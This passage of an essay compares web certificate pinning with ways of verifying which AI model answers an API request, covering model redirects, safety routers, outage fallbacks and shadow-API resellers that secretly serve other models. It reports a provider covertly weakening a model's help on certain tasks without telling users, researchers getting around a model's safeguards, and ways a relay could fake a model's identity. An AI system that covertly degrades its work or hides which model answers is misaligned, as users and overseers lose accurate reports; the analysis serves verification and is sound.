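Several developers objected in the discussion that followed. One argued that a security feature of this kind needs 10 or 15 years to catch on, and another that HPKP was meant for a minority of sites with unusual needs, so low use proved little. Both points are reasonable, but neither addresses the problem that hostile pins pose for the majority of sites, which have no use for the feature. Palmer replied that the strength of pinning, "run-time enforcement with hard-fail", was also its weakness.

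Chrome dropped HPKP in January 2019. Firefox disabled it that November, when Keeler (2019) called it "too dangerous to use" in *intent to unship*. Safari and Edge had never supported the header.

### Logging instead of refusing

The main replacement was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of issued certificates. It works as follows:

1. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs. Anyone can read them, and their design makes it possible to detect the removal or alteration of an entry.
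2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which serves as a receipt.
3. The site presents the receipts with its certificate, and the browser checks them.
4. The site's owner, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates in the site's name that the owner never requested.
5. If one turns up, the owner asks the authority to revoke it.

Chrome made logging compulsory for new certificates in 2018. Before that, a site could require it with a header called Expect-CT, which Palmer recommended in place of HPKP. Under this system, the browser rejects a certificate without receipts but accepts a logged one that an authority has issued to the wrong person, so the site's owner has to discover the error.

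Critics in the Chrome discussion pointed out that this could take a long time. The monitoring service has to detect the certificate, the owner has to contact an authority they may never have dealt with, and the revocation has to reach browsers. An attacker can collect passwords throughout. If nobody monitors a small site's entries, the certificate may never be noticed. Ryan Sleevi, another designer of HPKP, answered that the logs had already exposed several wrongly issued certificates, some of them malicious, and that blocking connections was not the only goal.

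The critics were right that a log doesn't help the first victims. But logging covers every public site, while HPKP covered a few thousand, and a log can reveal a false certificate before anyone uses it. Pins revealed one only when a browser that had stored them received it. A site that makes a mistake with logging can also recover by getting another certificate, which the bank in the example could not do.

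A site can still prevent some wrongly issued certificates by publishing a record in the domain name system that names the authorities allowed to issue its certificates. Keeler notes that this has been used much more widely than HPKP. Authorities check the record before they issue a certificate, but browsers don't check it, so it protects against mistakes by an honest authority but not against an authority that an attacker controls.

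### Where pinning survives

Chrome and Firefox kept their built-in pins when they dropped the header. In 2019 Firefox's list covered the services of Mozilla, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox and the Tor anonymity network. An Apple engineer said in the Chrome discussion that Safari accepted built-in pins but not the header because the browser maker can correct a built-in list without going through the site. Yahoo had recently needed such a correction, when changes at two certificate authorities threatened to break its pins.

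Mobile apps can use pins for the same reason. A bank that publishes its own app controls both the app and the server, so it can distribute new pins in an app update before it changes the server's key. Customers who don't install the update are still locked out.

SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, applies trust on first use to each machine's key by default. When the client refuses a changed key, the administrator can ask whoever runs the machine whether the change is genuine and, if so, delete the old key by hand. This works for a few technical users who know whom to ask, but it wouldn't work for a bank's customers.

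Pinning therefore works best where someone can repair a wrong pin by a route that the pin itself doesn't block.

### The 2027 change to authority keys

Pins fail when someone else changes the rules, and Chrome provides a current example. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google announced that Chrome will stop trusting ECDSA P-256 certificate authority keys from 15 March 2027. P-256 is a common type of key for digital signatures, and the change is part of a move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Visitors to a site that still depends on one of these keys will see a full-page warning.

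Hurst (2026) reports in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired certificates comes from an authority with a P-256 key somewhere in the chain. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, and most sites will get a replacement at an ordinary renewal without noticing. The rule doesn't cover a site's own key, or private authorities that an organisation has added to Chrome. HSTS rules need no change because they don't include keys.

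A client that has pinned only a P-256 authority key needs an update, because it will reject the replacement certificate as soon as the site installs it, which may be well before March 2027. Pinning the root instead of the intermediate won't always help. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) relays advice from Google's certificate authority to move to a different root.

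If browsers had kept HPKP, some sites would now be in serious trouble. Suppose a site had pinned two P-256 authority keys for a year. It could have started sending new pins on 3 December, but every visitor would have had to return within 102 days to receive them. If a visitor didn't, Chrome would reject the old certificate as untrusted and the new one as unpinned.

AI services are among those affected. KBY Technologies' *Chrome Will Distrust ECDSA P-256 CA Keys From 15 March 2027* (2026) cites a finding by the news site BleepingComputer that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic's API all had P-256 authority keys in their certificate chains. A developer who pinned one of those keys to be sure of reaching the right company will have to update the program even if the company's models don't change.

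## How the model behind a name gets replaced

When an AI company replaces the model behind a name, the product changes even though the web address, the certificate and often the name stay the same. This differs from a website replacing its key, which leaves the pages visitors see unchanged. Companies have replaced models for different reasons, and some of the substitutes were probably better than the originals. For each case, it helps to know who made the change, who learned of it, and whether the substitute was less capable, less safe or both.

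### Old names that lead to new models

When a company retires a model, it can return an error to any program that still requests it, or it can send the request to another model. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, chose the second option. Its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists eight models whose names still work but now lead to other models, usually Grok 4.3, so customers don't have to change their code "to avoid breakage".

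Since 15 May, xAI has sent requests for `grok-4-0709`, which looks like the name of a dated snapshot, to Grok 4.3. The newer model runs at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much it works through a problem before answering. A program that checks only the name it sends would miss the change. The developer might notice a different bill, because xAI charges the newer model's price.

It is hard to tell whether such a customer is worse off. xAI described Grok 4.3 as its most intelligent model yet, but the redirect uses the second lowest of its four reasoning settings. The notice gives the new prices and settings but doesn't compare how often the old and new models refuse harmful requests. A customer who chose the old model for its safety results would have to test the new one from scratch.

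The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) made a similar change on 10 September, when it launched V4.1 Flash. According to its launch notice, V4 Flash was already retired, and requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` now went to the new model. Yotta Labs, which rents out computing power, lists the old model at 284 billion parameters and the new one at 552 billion, with a different architecture (*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing*, 2026).

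DeepSeek also planned to send all requests for its larger model, V4 Pro, to V4.1 Flash from 14 September. Customers would have paid the lower Flash price until a V4.1 Pro was ready. DeepSeek justified this with tests that put V4.1 Flash ahead on performance, cost and speed, but Yotta Labs points out that DeepSeek's own scores were mixed. V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, against V4 Pro's 62.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult knowledge questions, it scored 36.8 against V4 Pro's 42.7. The switch would probably have improved customers' coding tools but made reference services worse.

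DeepSeek cancelled its plan to replace V4 Pro. On 11 September it announced that it would keep the model available at the same price because users had asked for it, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). The company's English launch notice still described the plan in November. Anyone who compiled a list of models from that page would have recorded a replacement that never happened, even though DeepSeek did not intend to mislead.

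DeepSeek also replaces models without redirecting any names. In August 2026 it replaced the preview of V4 Pro with the full version and kept the same model names. In October it put a new version of V4.1 Flash behind the existing name `deepseek-flash`. This version scored 42.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly matching V4 Pro, according to scores that Yotta Labs collected. A customer who tested `deepseek-flash` in September and rejected it for knowledge questions would have been relying on an outdated result by late October.

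Retirement redirects have a reasonable purpose. Keeping an old model running takes up chips that could serve its successor, and a program that stops working overnight may harm its users more than one whose answers change slightly. Still, xAI and DeepSeek have chosen to fail open, as many mail servers do when encryption is unavailable. Their customers get a different model from the one they requested and have to read the companies' notices to find out which.

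### Requests moved for safety

A retirement redirect sends every request for a model name to a different model. A safety router redirects individual requests based on their content, so a customer may get two models in one conversation.

OpenAI began testing such a router in ChatGPT in September 2025. Many users of GPT-4o, an older model, reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system might switch to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons before answering when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to one message at a time.

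The substitute, GPT-5, was the newer model, and OpenAI intended it to handle these conversations with extra care, so in web terms the change was closer to an upgrade than a downgrade. The users' reaction suggests that people can care which model answers them even when the company considers the replacement better.

Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". This is better than concealment, but it helps only users who already suspect a switch. Marlinspike's victims had much the same problem, because they had to notice that the padlock was missing.

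OpenAI also sent some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older and less capable GPT-5.2. A safety router can be designed to do this, because a model that is worse at breaking into computers is less useful to an attacker.

Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's help page, the model's classifiers are designed to "visibly fall back" to an Opus model when a request involves certain risky areas. At launch that model was Opus 4.8, and the areas included cybersecurity and biology. Fortune's *anthropic releases its first mythos model to the public* (2026) reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

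An Anthropic representative told Fortune that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first, but that the company wanted to safely make the model generally available as soon as it could. This is a fair defence, because Anthropic's realistic alternatives were to refuse flagged requests outright or release the model later, and most customers would probably prefer an answer from Opus 4.8 to either. Customers also learn of the switch when it happens.

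### The safeguard that Fable 5's users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that worked quite differently. Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Anthropic described this safeguard in the model's system card, the document of test results and safety measures that it publishes with a new model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage.

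These requests stayed with Fable 5, but Anthropic made Fable 5 worse at them. The card named three methods, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers added to the model's internal signals while it runs, which push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, often new ones added to the model, and leaves the rest alone.

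Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It did not plan to notify users when the safeguard was active.

This safeguard would have been very hard to detect with a pin. The label "Fable 5" on a response would still have been correct. A hash of the main weight files would not have changed under prompt modification or steering, or under fine-tuning if the extra weights were stored in a separate file. Only a record of the whole serving configuration could have revealed the change, and Anthropic would have had to supply that record.

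Anthropic had a safety reason for the restriction. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes its concern about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. But the secrecy immediately caused an outcry. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls it "shockingly hostile".

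The critics were also right that an engineer who got poor advice about a training system couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. Researchers who measured Fable 5 on such tasks would have published scores that reflected the safeguard as much as the model.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. In it, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which the company said let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

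If a notice appears whenever a classifier flags a request, someone can reword the request until the notice disappears, and so learn the classifier's limits. A classifier broad enough to resist this also flags more innocent requests, so showing the notice also harms customers who have done nothing wrong.

But hiding the safeguard shifted the burden to people who couldn't know they were bearing it. Anthropic had also accepted visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where it had at least as much reason to fear probing. It concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In the changelog of its revised system card, Anthropic records the move to an Opus fallback and notes that the safeguard no longer differs in nature from Fable 5's others.

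Some press accounts confused the two safeguards. WinBuzzer described the hidden one as a measure against distillation (training one model on another's answers), but the passage in the system card was about helping people build frontier models, whatever data they used. The figures are also easy to mix up. The 5% is the share of sessions for the fallback that Anthropic announced at launch, and the 0.03% is the share of traffic for the hidden safeguard.

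### Substitutes during an outage

Models also get replaced when a service returns an error or takes too long to respond. A developer may set up a program to send the same request to a second AI service when this happens. Some developers leave this to a gateway, a service that passes requests to many models. Either way, the person who set up the fallback knows about it, but the person reading the answer usually doesn't.

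The second-choice model may be as good as the first, but developers pick it mainly because it is available and may never have run their safety tests on it. For example, an app that screens messages from teenagers might run for an hour on a model that nobody had tested for that purpose.

An outage fallback also lets an outside attacker on the network cause a downgrade. Encryption stops the attacker from changing requests or answers, but not from blocking the connection. If the attacker blocks every attempt to reach the preferred service, the program will switch to its second choice. The POODLE attack exploited the same fallback behavior in browsers.

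This is the AI case that most resembles the problem HSTS was designed for. The developer and the operator of the preferred service both want the better mode, but an outsider interferes. A stored rule that makes the app stop instead of continuing would defeat the attack, and the developer controls the app and can add the rule alone. However, the app would also stop working during every real outage.

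### Resellers

The clearest evidence of undisclosed substitution comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of resellers it calls "shadow APIs". These services sell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests, and they bypass the developers' regional restrictions. They appeal to customers because the official services can be expensive and are unavailable in some countries, including China.

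The audit began with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. A search of public code for the addresses of these APIs eventually found 17 services used in 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the time the audit was written up.

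The team then tested three of the 17 in depth, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. All three offered the same eight models, giving 24 combinations of service and model, or endpoints. The team sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. At another three, the answers matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly.

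Fingerprinting can make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues call a match supporting evidence, not proof. But in a trial with models they ran themselves, the method wrongly flagged an honest endpoint only 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so errors are unlikely to explain most of the 11.

Some of the apparent substitutions fit the obvious motive of saving money. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small model with freely available weights. One that advertised GPT-4o-mini seemed to be running Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. A customer could easily miss that swap, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where they scored 3.33% and 14.44%.

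In four of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to do that. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the reseller may have redirected an old name to whatever model it had available. The 45.83% is therefore a rate of apparent mismatches, and the share of customers who got a worse model was probably lower.

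The audit's most alarming result was on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing examination. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. The fingerprints at all three shadow APIs matched Gemini-2.5-flash, although one match was poor, so substitution of a cheaper model may not explain the gap.

The largest loss of accuracy occurred where the evidence for a different model was weakest. The right model may have been running with the wrong settings, for instance with its reasoning turned off or its answers cut short. The three services agreed with the official answers at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%, which might mean they shared a supplier or a configuration. Zhang and colleagues note that performance figures alone cannot establish the cause. If the settings were to blame, pinning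 the model's weights would not have caught the problem at any of the three services.

Shadow APIs gave more harmful answers than the official service in some tests and less harmful answers in others. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised in various ways, and another model scored how harmful each answer was from 0 to 1. With one disguise, GPT-5-mini's score rose only slightly, from 0.02 through the official service to 0.04 through a shadow API. When the request was written with its characters reversed, Gemini-2.5-flash's score fell from 0.90 through the official service to about 0.67 through the shadow APIs.

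A service may have scored lower because its model was less capable, rather than safer. The score also depends on whether the answer is useful, and a model that can't decipher reversed text can't give useful help with the request it contains. Researchers who tested Gemini-2.5-flash through one of these services would have reported that it resisted the attack better than it did, and other people might have relied on that result.

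### The cases side by side

| Case | Who made the change | Who learned of it | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired Grok names | Provider | Developers who read the notice | Newer model, often with little or no reasoning | No comparison in the notice |
| Retired DeepSeek V4 Flash names | Provider | Developers who read the notice | Higher on coding, slightly lower on Humanity's Last Exam | No comparison in the notice |
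| ChatGPT's safety router | Provider | Users who asked | Newer or reasoning model | Meant to be safer on sensitive topics |
| Fable 5's announced fallback | Provider | The user, each time | Lower | Meant to be safer |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Provider | Readers of the system card | Lower on one subject | Meant to avoid speeding up other developers |
| Outage fallback | Developer or gateway | Whoever set it up | Depends on the second choice | Often untested |
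| Shadow APIs | Reseller | Nobody | Often lower | Harmfulness scores moved both ways |

No provider in these cases knowingly replaced a safe model with a less safe one. Providers that cited safety meant the substitute to reduce some risk, and the retirement notices left open whether the substitute was less safe. This is only weakly reassuring, because a provider that secretly served a less safe model would have every reason to keep it out of such a table. Still, the documented problem is mostly that customers don't know which model they are getting, and only sometimes that it is worse.

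### Who the adversary is

HSTS defends against attackers on the network, but when an AI service accepts only HTTPS, encryption already prevents most such attacks. Someone on a café's Wi-Fi can't change the model name in a request or replace the answer without a false certificate, and the defences against false certificates are the same as for any website. A network attacker can block a connection to trigger an outage fallback, but otherwise has little opportunity to choose the model.

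Resellers and the providers themselves could still replace the model. A reseller most closely resembles the attacker in SSL stripping, because it sits between two connections, much as Marlinspike's tool did. It receives the customer's request over one and, if it is honest, sends it to the model's developer over the other. Both connections may be encrypted, but the customer can't tell from either one what happened in between.

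Suppose a hospital buys access to a model through an authorised cloud platform. The hospital and the model's developer both want the hospital to get the real model. The developer could publish a rule about how its model must be served, and the hospital's software could store that rule and refuse any service that breaks it. This arrangement is close to HSTS, with the platform in the attacker's place.

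However, the hospital would have to get the rule by a route that bypasses the platform, much as a preload list arrives with the browser. A browser accepts an HSTS rule only over a connection that an attacker can't forge, but everything the hospital receives comes through the platform, which could remove or rewrite the rule. The software would also need something to check the rule against. A browser can tell whether a connection uses HTTPS, but the software couldn't rely on the model name in an answer, because the platform could have filled it in. The developer would have to attach proof of the model's identity to each answer, in a form the platform can't imitate.

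The comparison with the web is weaker for shadow APIs. The customer may be using one because the developer refuses to serve their country, and reselling access breaks the developer's terms, so the developer has little reason to help this customer verify anything. A web visitor who refuses a stripped connection can still use the bank's HTTPS page, but a researcher who refuses the shadow API's answers may have no other way to reach the model.

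The comparison largely fails when the provider itself makes the change, because a site can cancel its own HSTS rule. If xAI had issued such a rule for `grok-4-0709`, it could have cancelled the rule on 15 May and redirected the name to Grok 4.3 a moment later. Every client would have accepted the new model while behaving correctly.

A rule that the provider couldn't cancel would be stricter. Suppose that in April 2026 xAI had promised that `grok-4-0709` would mean one exact model for a year, and clients had stored the promise so that xAI couldn't withdraw it. In May xAI would have had to choose between maintaining the old model and losing those customers until the following April. Like key pinning, this could lock out people who would have accepted the replacement. A provider that expected to change its models often wouldn't make the promise. A dishonest provider could make it and then send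 false labels, because clients would rely on the provider to report which model had answered.

Publicity has so far had more effect on providers than any technical rule. DeepSeek dropped its plan for V4 Pro after users objected, and Anthropic changed Fable 5's hidden safeguard after people read page 13 of the system card. In both cases the company had published its plans, customers found the passage, and the reversal took about two days. This resembles Certificate Transparency more than HSTS, because it depended on people reading a public record and complaining. It also depended on the companies' willingness to disclose their plans. The resellers in the CISPA audit had made no such disclosure, and detecting a problem took thousands of test questions.

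## What could stand in for a certificate

The hospital in the last example could store the rule "accept only this model", but its software would need a definition of "this model" to check what it receives against. A website's certificate provides one by tying a domain name to a public key. Four things could plausibly do the same for an AI model: its name, a digest of its weights, a digest of its whole serving configuration, and a profile of its behaviour. They differ in how much of the service they hold fixed and in who can check them.

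### The model's name

AI companies already give every customer a model name to pin. Pinning it fixes whatever the company promises to keep the same, which differs among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reference page says snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version" so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. The only snapshot it lists is the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Older names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` at least included a date, so developers could tell two versions apart.

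A provider can repair a model even when its name is fixed. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The names stayed the same, but OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A strict reading of "lock in" would have ruled out the fix and left those customers with the bug.

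Anthropic's promise is more exact, since it covers the weights but not the infrastructure around them. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. Google promises the least, saying only that its stable models "usually don't change". Its `latest` aliases move to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

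A client that stores a name also needs to know how long the name will last. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. It also offers a machine-readable `shutdown_date` field, which a client could use much as a browser uses `max-age`. But in October 2026 OpenAI gave customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice when its policy seems to entitle them to six. It gave no reason in its list of retirements.

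Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, after which requests fail with a "not found" error. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate on their cloud platforms, so a model name can stop working on one platform while still working on another.

Google has both returned errors for old models and redirected requests to newer ones. Google says that on its cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. In the separate Gemini API, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, eight weeks later, it deprecated the model and announced that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

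More redirects followed. In September Google told customers that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October as its most capable model, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

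| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a fixed name promises | Consistent performance and behaviour | The same weights, though not the same router or classifiers | A model that usually doesn't change |
| Notice of retirement | Six months, three months or about two weeks, by type of model | At least 60 days | At least two weeks for previews; 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
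| What happens to later requests | They fail | They fail | Many go to another model |

Pinning a name works best with a provider that returns errors instead of redirecting requests. Even then, the customer has to trust the provider to give the true name in its responses.

### A digest of the weights

A weights digest removes the ambiguity about names. A program computes the digest by running the model's files through SHA-256, which produces the same type of 32-byte hash that HPKP used for keys. If a company published the digest of each model, changing even one weight under the old name would make the published digest false.

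The digest doesn't cover the rest of the serving configuration, which can still change. Only someone who has the files can easily check the digest, which for a closed model means the company or an auditor it admits. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, so an auditor could in principle check an old digest long after the model is retired. But customers would still have to take the company's word that those files produced their answers.

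A weights digest is also too sensitive in some ways. If an engineer saves the same weights in another file format, the digest changes even though the model doesn't. The more important case is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory and usually runs faster. Four bits can encode sixteen values, which for one block of weights might run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A weight of 0.337 in that block becomes 0.3, and a weight of −0.052 becomes −0.1. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4.

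Almost every weight has now changed slightly, and so has the digest. Whether the model's safety has changed is an empirical question.

### What quantization and light fine-tuning do to safety

Ordinary quality tests can miss the damage. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier work in which quantized models lost safety training while their perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed good. It also cites other experiments in which some weaknesses appeared only after 4-bit quantization, and quantized models recovered up to 83% of sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget.

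The effect doesn't always go in that direction. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes in its review of the research that compression can make a model refuse less or more, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness.

The quantization method seems to matter a great deal. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit of compressed models in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in models that used AWQ or GPTQ, or had only two or three bits per weight. In models that used Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, refusal rates never changed by more than 3 points. AWQ and GPTQ models usually have four bits per weight too, so "a 4-bit version" is too vague a description for a safety claim.

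These studies do not establish the cause, because none of them compared quantization with another change of the same size. If a model is almost equally likely to refuse or answer a request, any small change to its weights may change its decision. The cause would matter to someone designing a better quantization method, but a customer who relied on the old refusal rate is misled whatever the cause.

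Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety as much as fine-tuning on harmful data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmless examples sharply raised the share of harmful requests a model answered, sometimes to its maximum after only 100 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though in this case less so than after training on harmful material.

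The maths experiment used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small set of extra weights. An operator can keep these weights in a separate file, so a useful digest would have to cover every file the service loads.

These results support a strict digest more than they first seem to, because a change of precision is often harmless but nobody can tell without testing the result. A developer could avoid most of the false alarms by testing each version it serves and publishing its digest. A client would then accept the 16-bit version and the tested 4-bit version, and reject a 3-bit version that somebody made later.

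### A digest of the whole serving configuration

The digest could also cover the rest of the service. No standard defines one for this purpose, but the construction is simple:

1. The provider lists the weights and every component of the serving configuration, down to the classifiers' thresholds, the fallback models and the version of the serving software.
2. It computes a digest of each component.
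3. It puts these digests in a file, in a fixed order, and computes a digest of that file.

A change to any listed component changes the final digest. The provider can keep the system prompt and classifiers secret because it publishes only their digests. The list matters as much as the hash, because a component missing from it can change without affecting the digest.

A large service would have many such digests at once. OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and it sells GPT-6 Astra at several speeds, which may involve different hardware or software. Users' settings would add to the number of digests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, if a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a classifier blocks a request, instead of continuing with an answer from an Opus model.

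The digest would also change often. If a provider adjusted a classifier's threshold twice a week, clients that pinned the exact configuration would fail twice a week. A client could fail less often by pinning only some components, much as a site using HPKP could pin an authority's key and stay free to replace its own. But a client that pinned the weights and precision and ignored the classifiers, for instance, would not detect it if the provider removed them.

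This is even harder for outsiders to check than a weights digest. An auditor would need the weights, the secret prompt, the classifiers and some way of knowing that the running service used them.

### A profile of behaviour

A behavioural profile is a record of how a model responds to a chosen set of prompts, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses or the wording of its answers. A client would store the profile and compare later answers with it. Unlike a digest, a profile needs no cooperation from the provider, so any customer who can pay for the test prompts can check it. It also measures something close to what the customer cares about. If quantizing a model doesn't change how often it refuses, a profile of its refusals correctly stays the same.

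However, a profile pins behaviour only on requests like those in the test. Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A test of 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary traffic would have had about a 74% chance (0.9997^1000) of never triggering it.

The same model also gives different answers to the same question, because the service picks words partly at random. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites studies in which judgments of whether an answer was safe changed with the random seed or the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness.

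Customers used to be able to reduce this variation by fixing the temperature, but providers are taking the option away. Anthropic removed the setting from its newest API version in October 2026, and Google deprecated its own in July. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also stopped offering log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word in its output. A tester who can't control the temperature or see these probabilities has to send more questions to reach the same confidence.

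A profile can't conclusively identify a model, either. Two different models may behave alike on the test, and a model may fail to match its own profile on a bad run. A client that refused service over a mismatch would need a threshold for what counts as a match and would sometimes be wrong, whereas a browser only has to check whether two keys are identical.

### Why a model can't prove who it is

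A browser can rely on the signature in a TLS handshake because only the site should have the private key, and the server can sign with that key without revealing it. A model has no comparable secret, because anyone who copies its weights has the complete model.

A developer could try to make a model identifiable by training it to answer a strange question with a secret phrase, but anyone who saw the exchange once could repeat the phrase. A dishonest relay could also forward that question to the real model and send the customer's next request to a cheaper one. Asking the model for its name provides even weaker evidence, because the operator can put any name in the system prompt.

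The developer can hold a private key and sign every answer together with the model's name. This would help a hospital that reaches the developer's servers through a relay, because the relay could not forge the signature. It would help less when the cloud platform runs the model on its own machines, because the platform would probably need the signing key. It would not restrain the developer, who could sign an answer from any model.

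A substitute for a website's certificate would therefore have to do two things. The first is to tie a model's name to a digest. An outside body could do this with existing technology by signing a statement that the two belong together, much as a certificate authority ties a domain to a key. The second, harder task is to tie the digest to a particular answer. In TLS, the handshake does the equivalent by producing secret keys that protect everything the server sends afterwards. Doing this for a remote model would take special hardware or cryptographic proofs.

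### Claude Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Fable 5 shows that a lot can change while a provider keeps its promise about a model's name. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June and suspended access for everyone three days later, after the US government applied export controls. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

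Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, so a programmer with an ordinary debugging task was more likely to get an answer from Opus 4.8 in July than in early June, even though the name of the model they had selected had not changed.

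Anthropic then loosened the biology safeguards. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. On 6 August Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design were still redirected.

By then, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 probably didn't exist when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5 for at least a year after its release and Opus 5 until at least 24 July 2027, which suggests that Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Fable 5.

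The August classifier also reached Anthropic's own apps and API first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms "to follow". In the meantime, two customers could send the same medical question to the same model name on the same day and get answers from different models.

| Change | Pin on the name | Weights digest | Configuration digest | Behavioural profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cybersecurity classifier, July | Missed | Missed | Noticed | Noticed if the test included borderline security or debugging tasks |
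| Biology fallback moved to Opus 5, by August | Noticed only if the client also had a list of permitted fallback models | Missed, if it covered only Fable 5 | Noticed | Noticed if the test included flagged biology questions |
| New biology classifier, August | Missed | Missed | Noticed | Very likely noticed if the test included everyday medical questions |

The table assumes that Anthropic left Fable 5's weights alone, as it promises to. A weights digest has another problem, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners. If the two products use identical weight files, a client that checked only the digest would accept Mythos 5 in place of Fable 5.

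The configuration digest would have revealed all three changes, but not that the July classifier blocked more and the August one blocked less. A behavioural profile would have shown the direction. Developers could have built a crude one with little effort, because Anthropic labels each answer with the model that wrote it. A developer who counted the answers from an Opus model would probably have seen their share rise for coding in July and fall for medicine in August.

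### Where pinning works: downloaded weights

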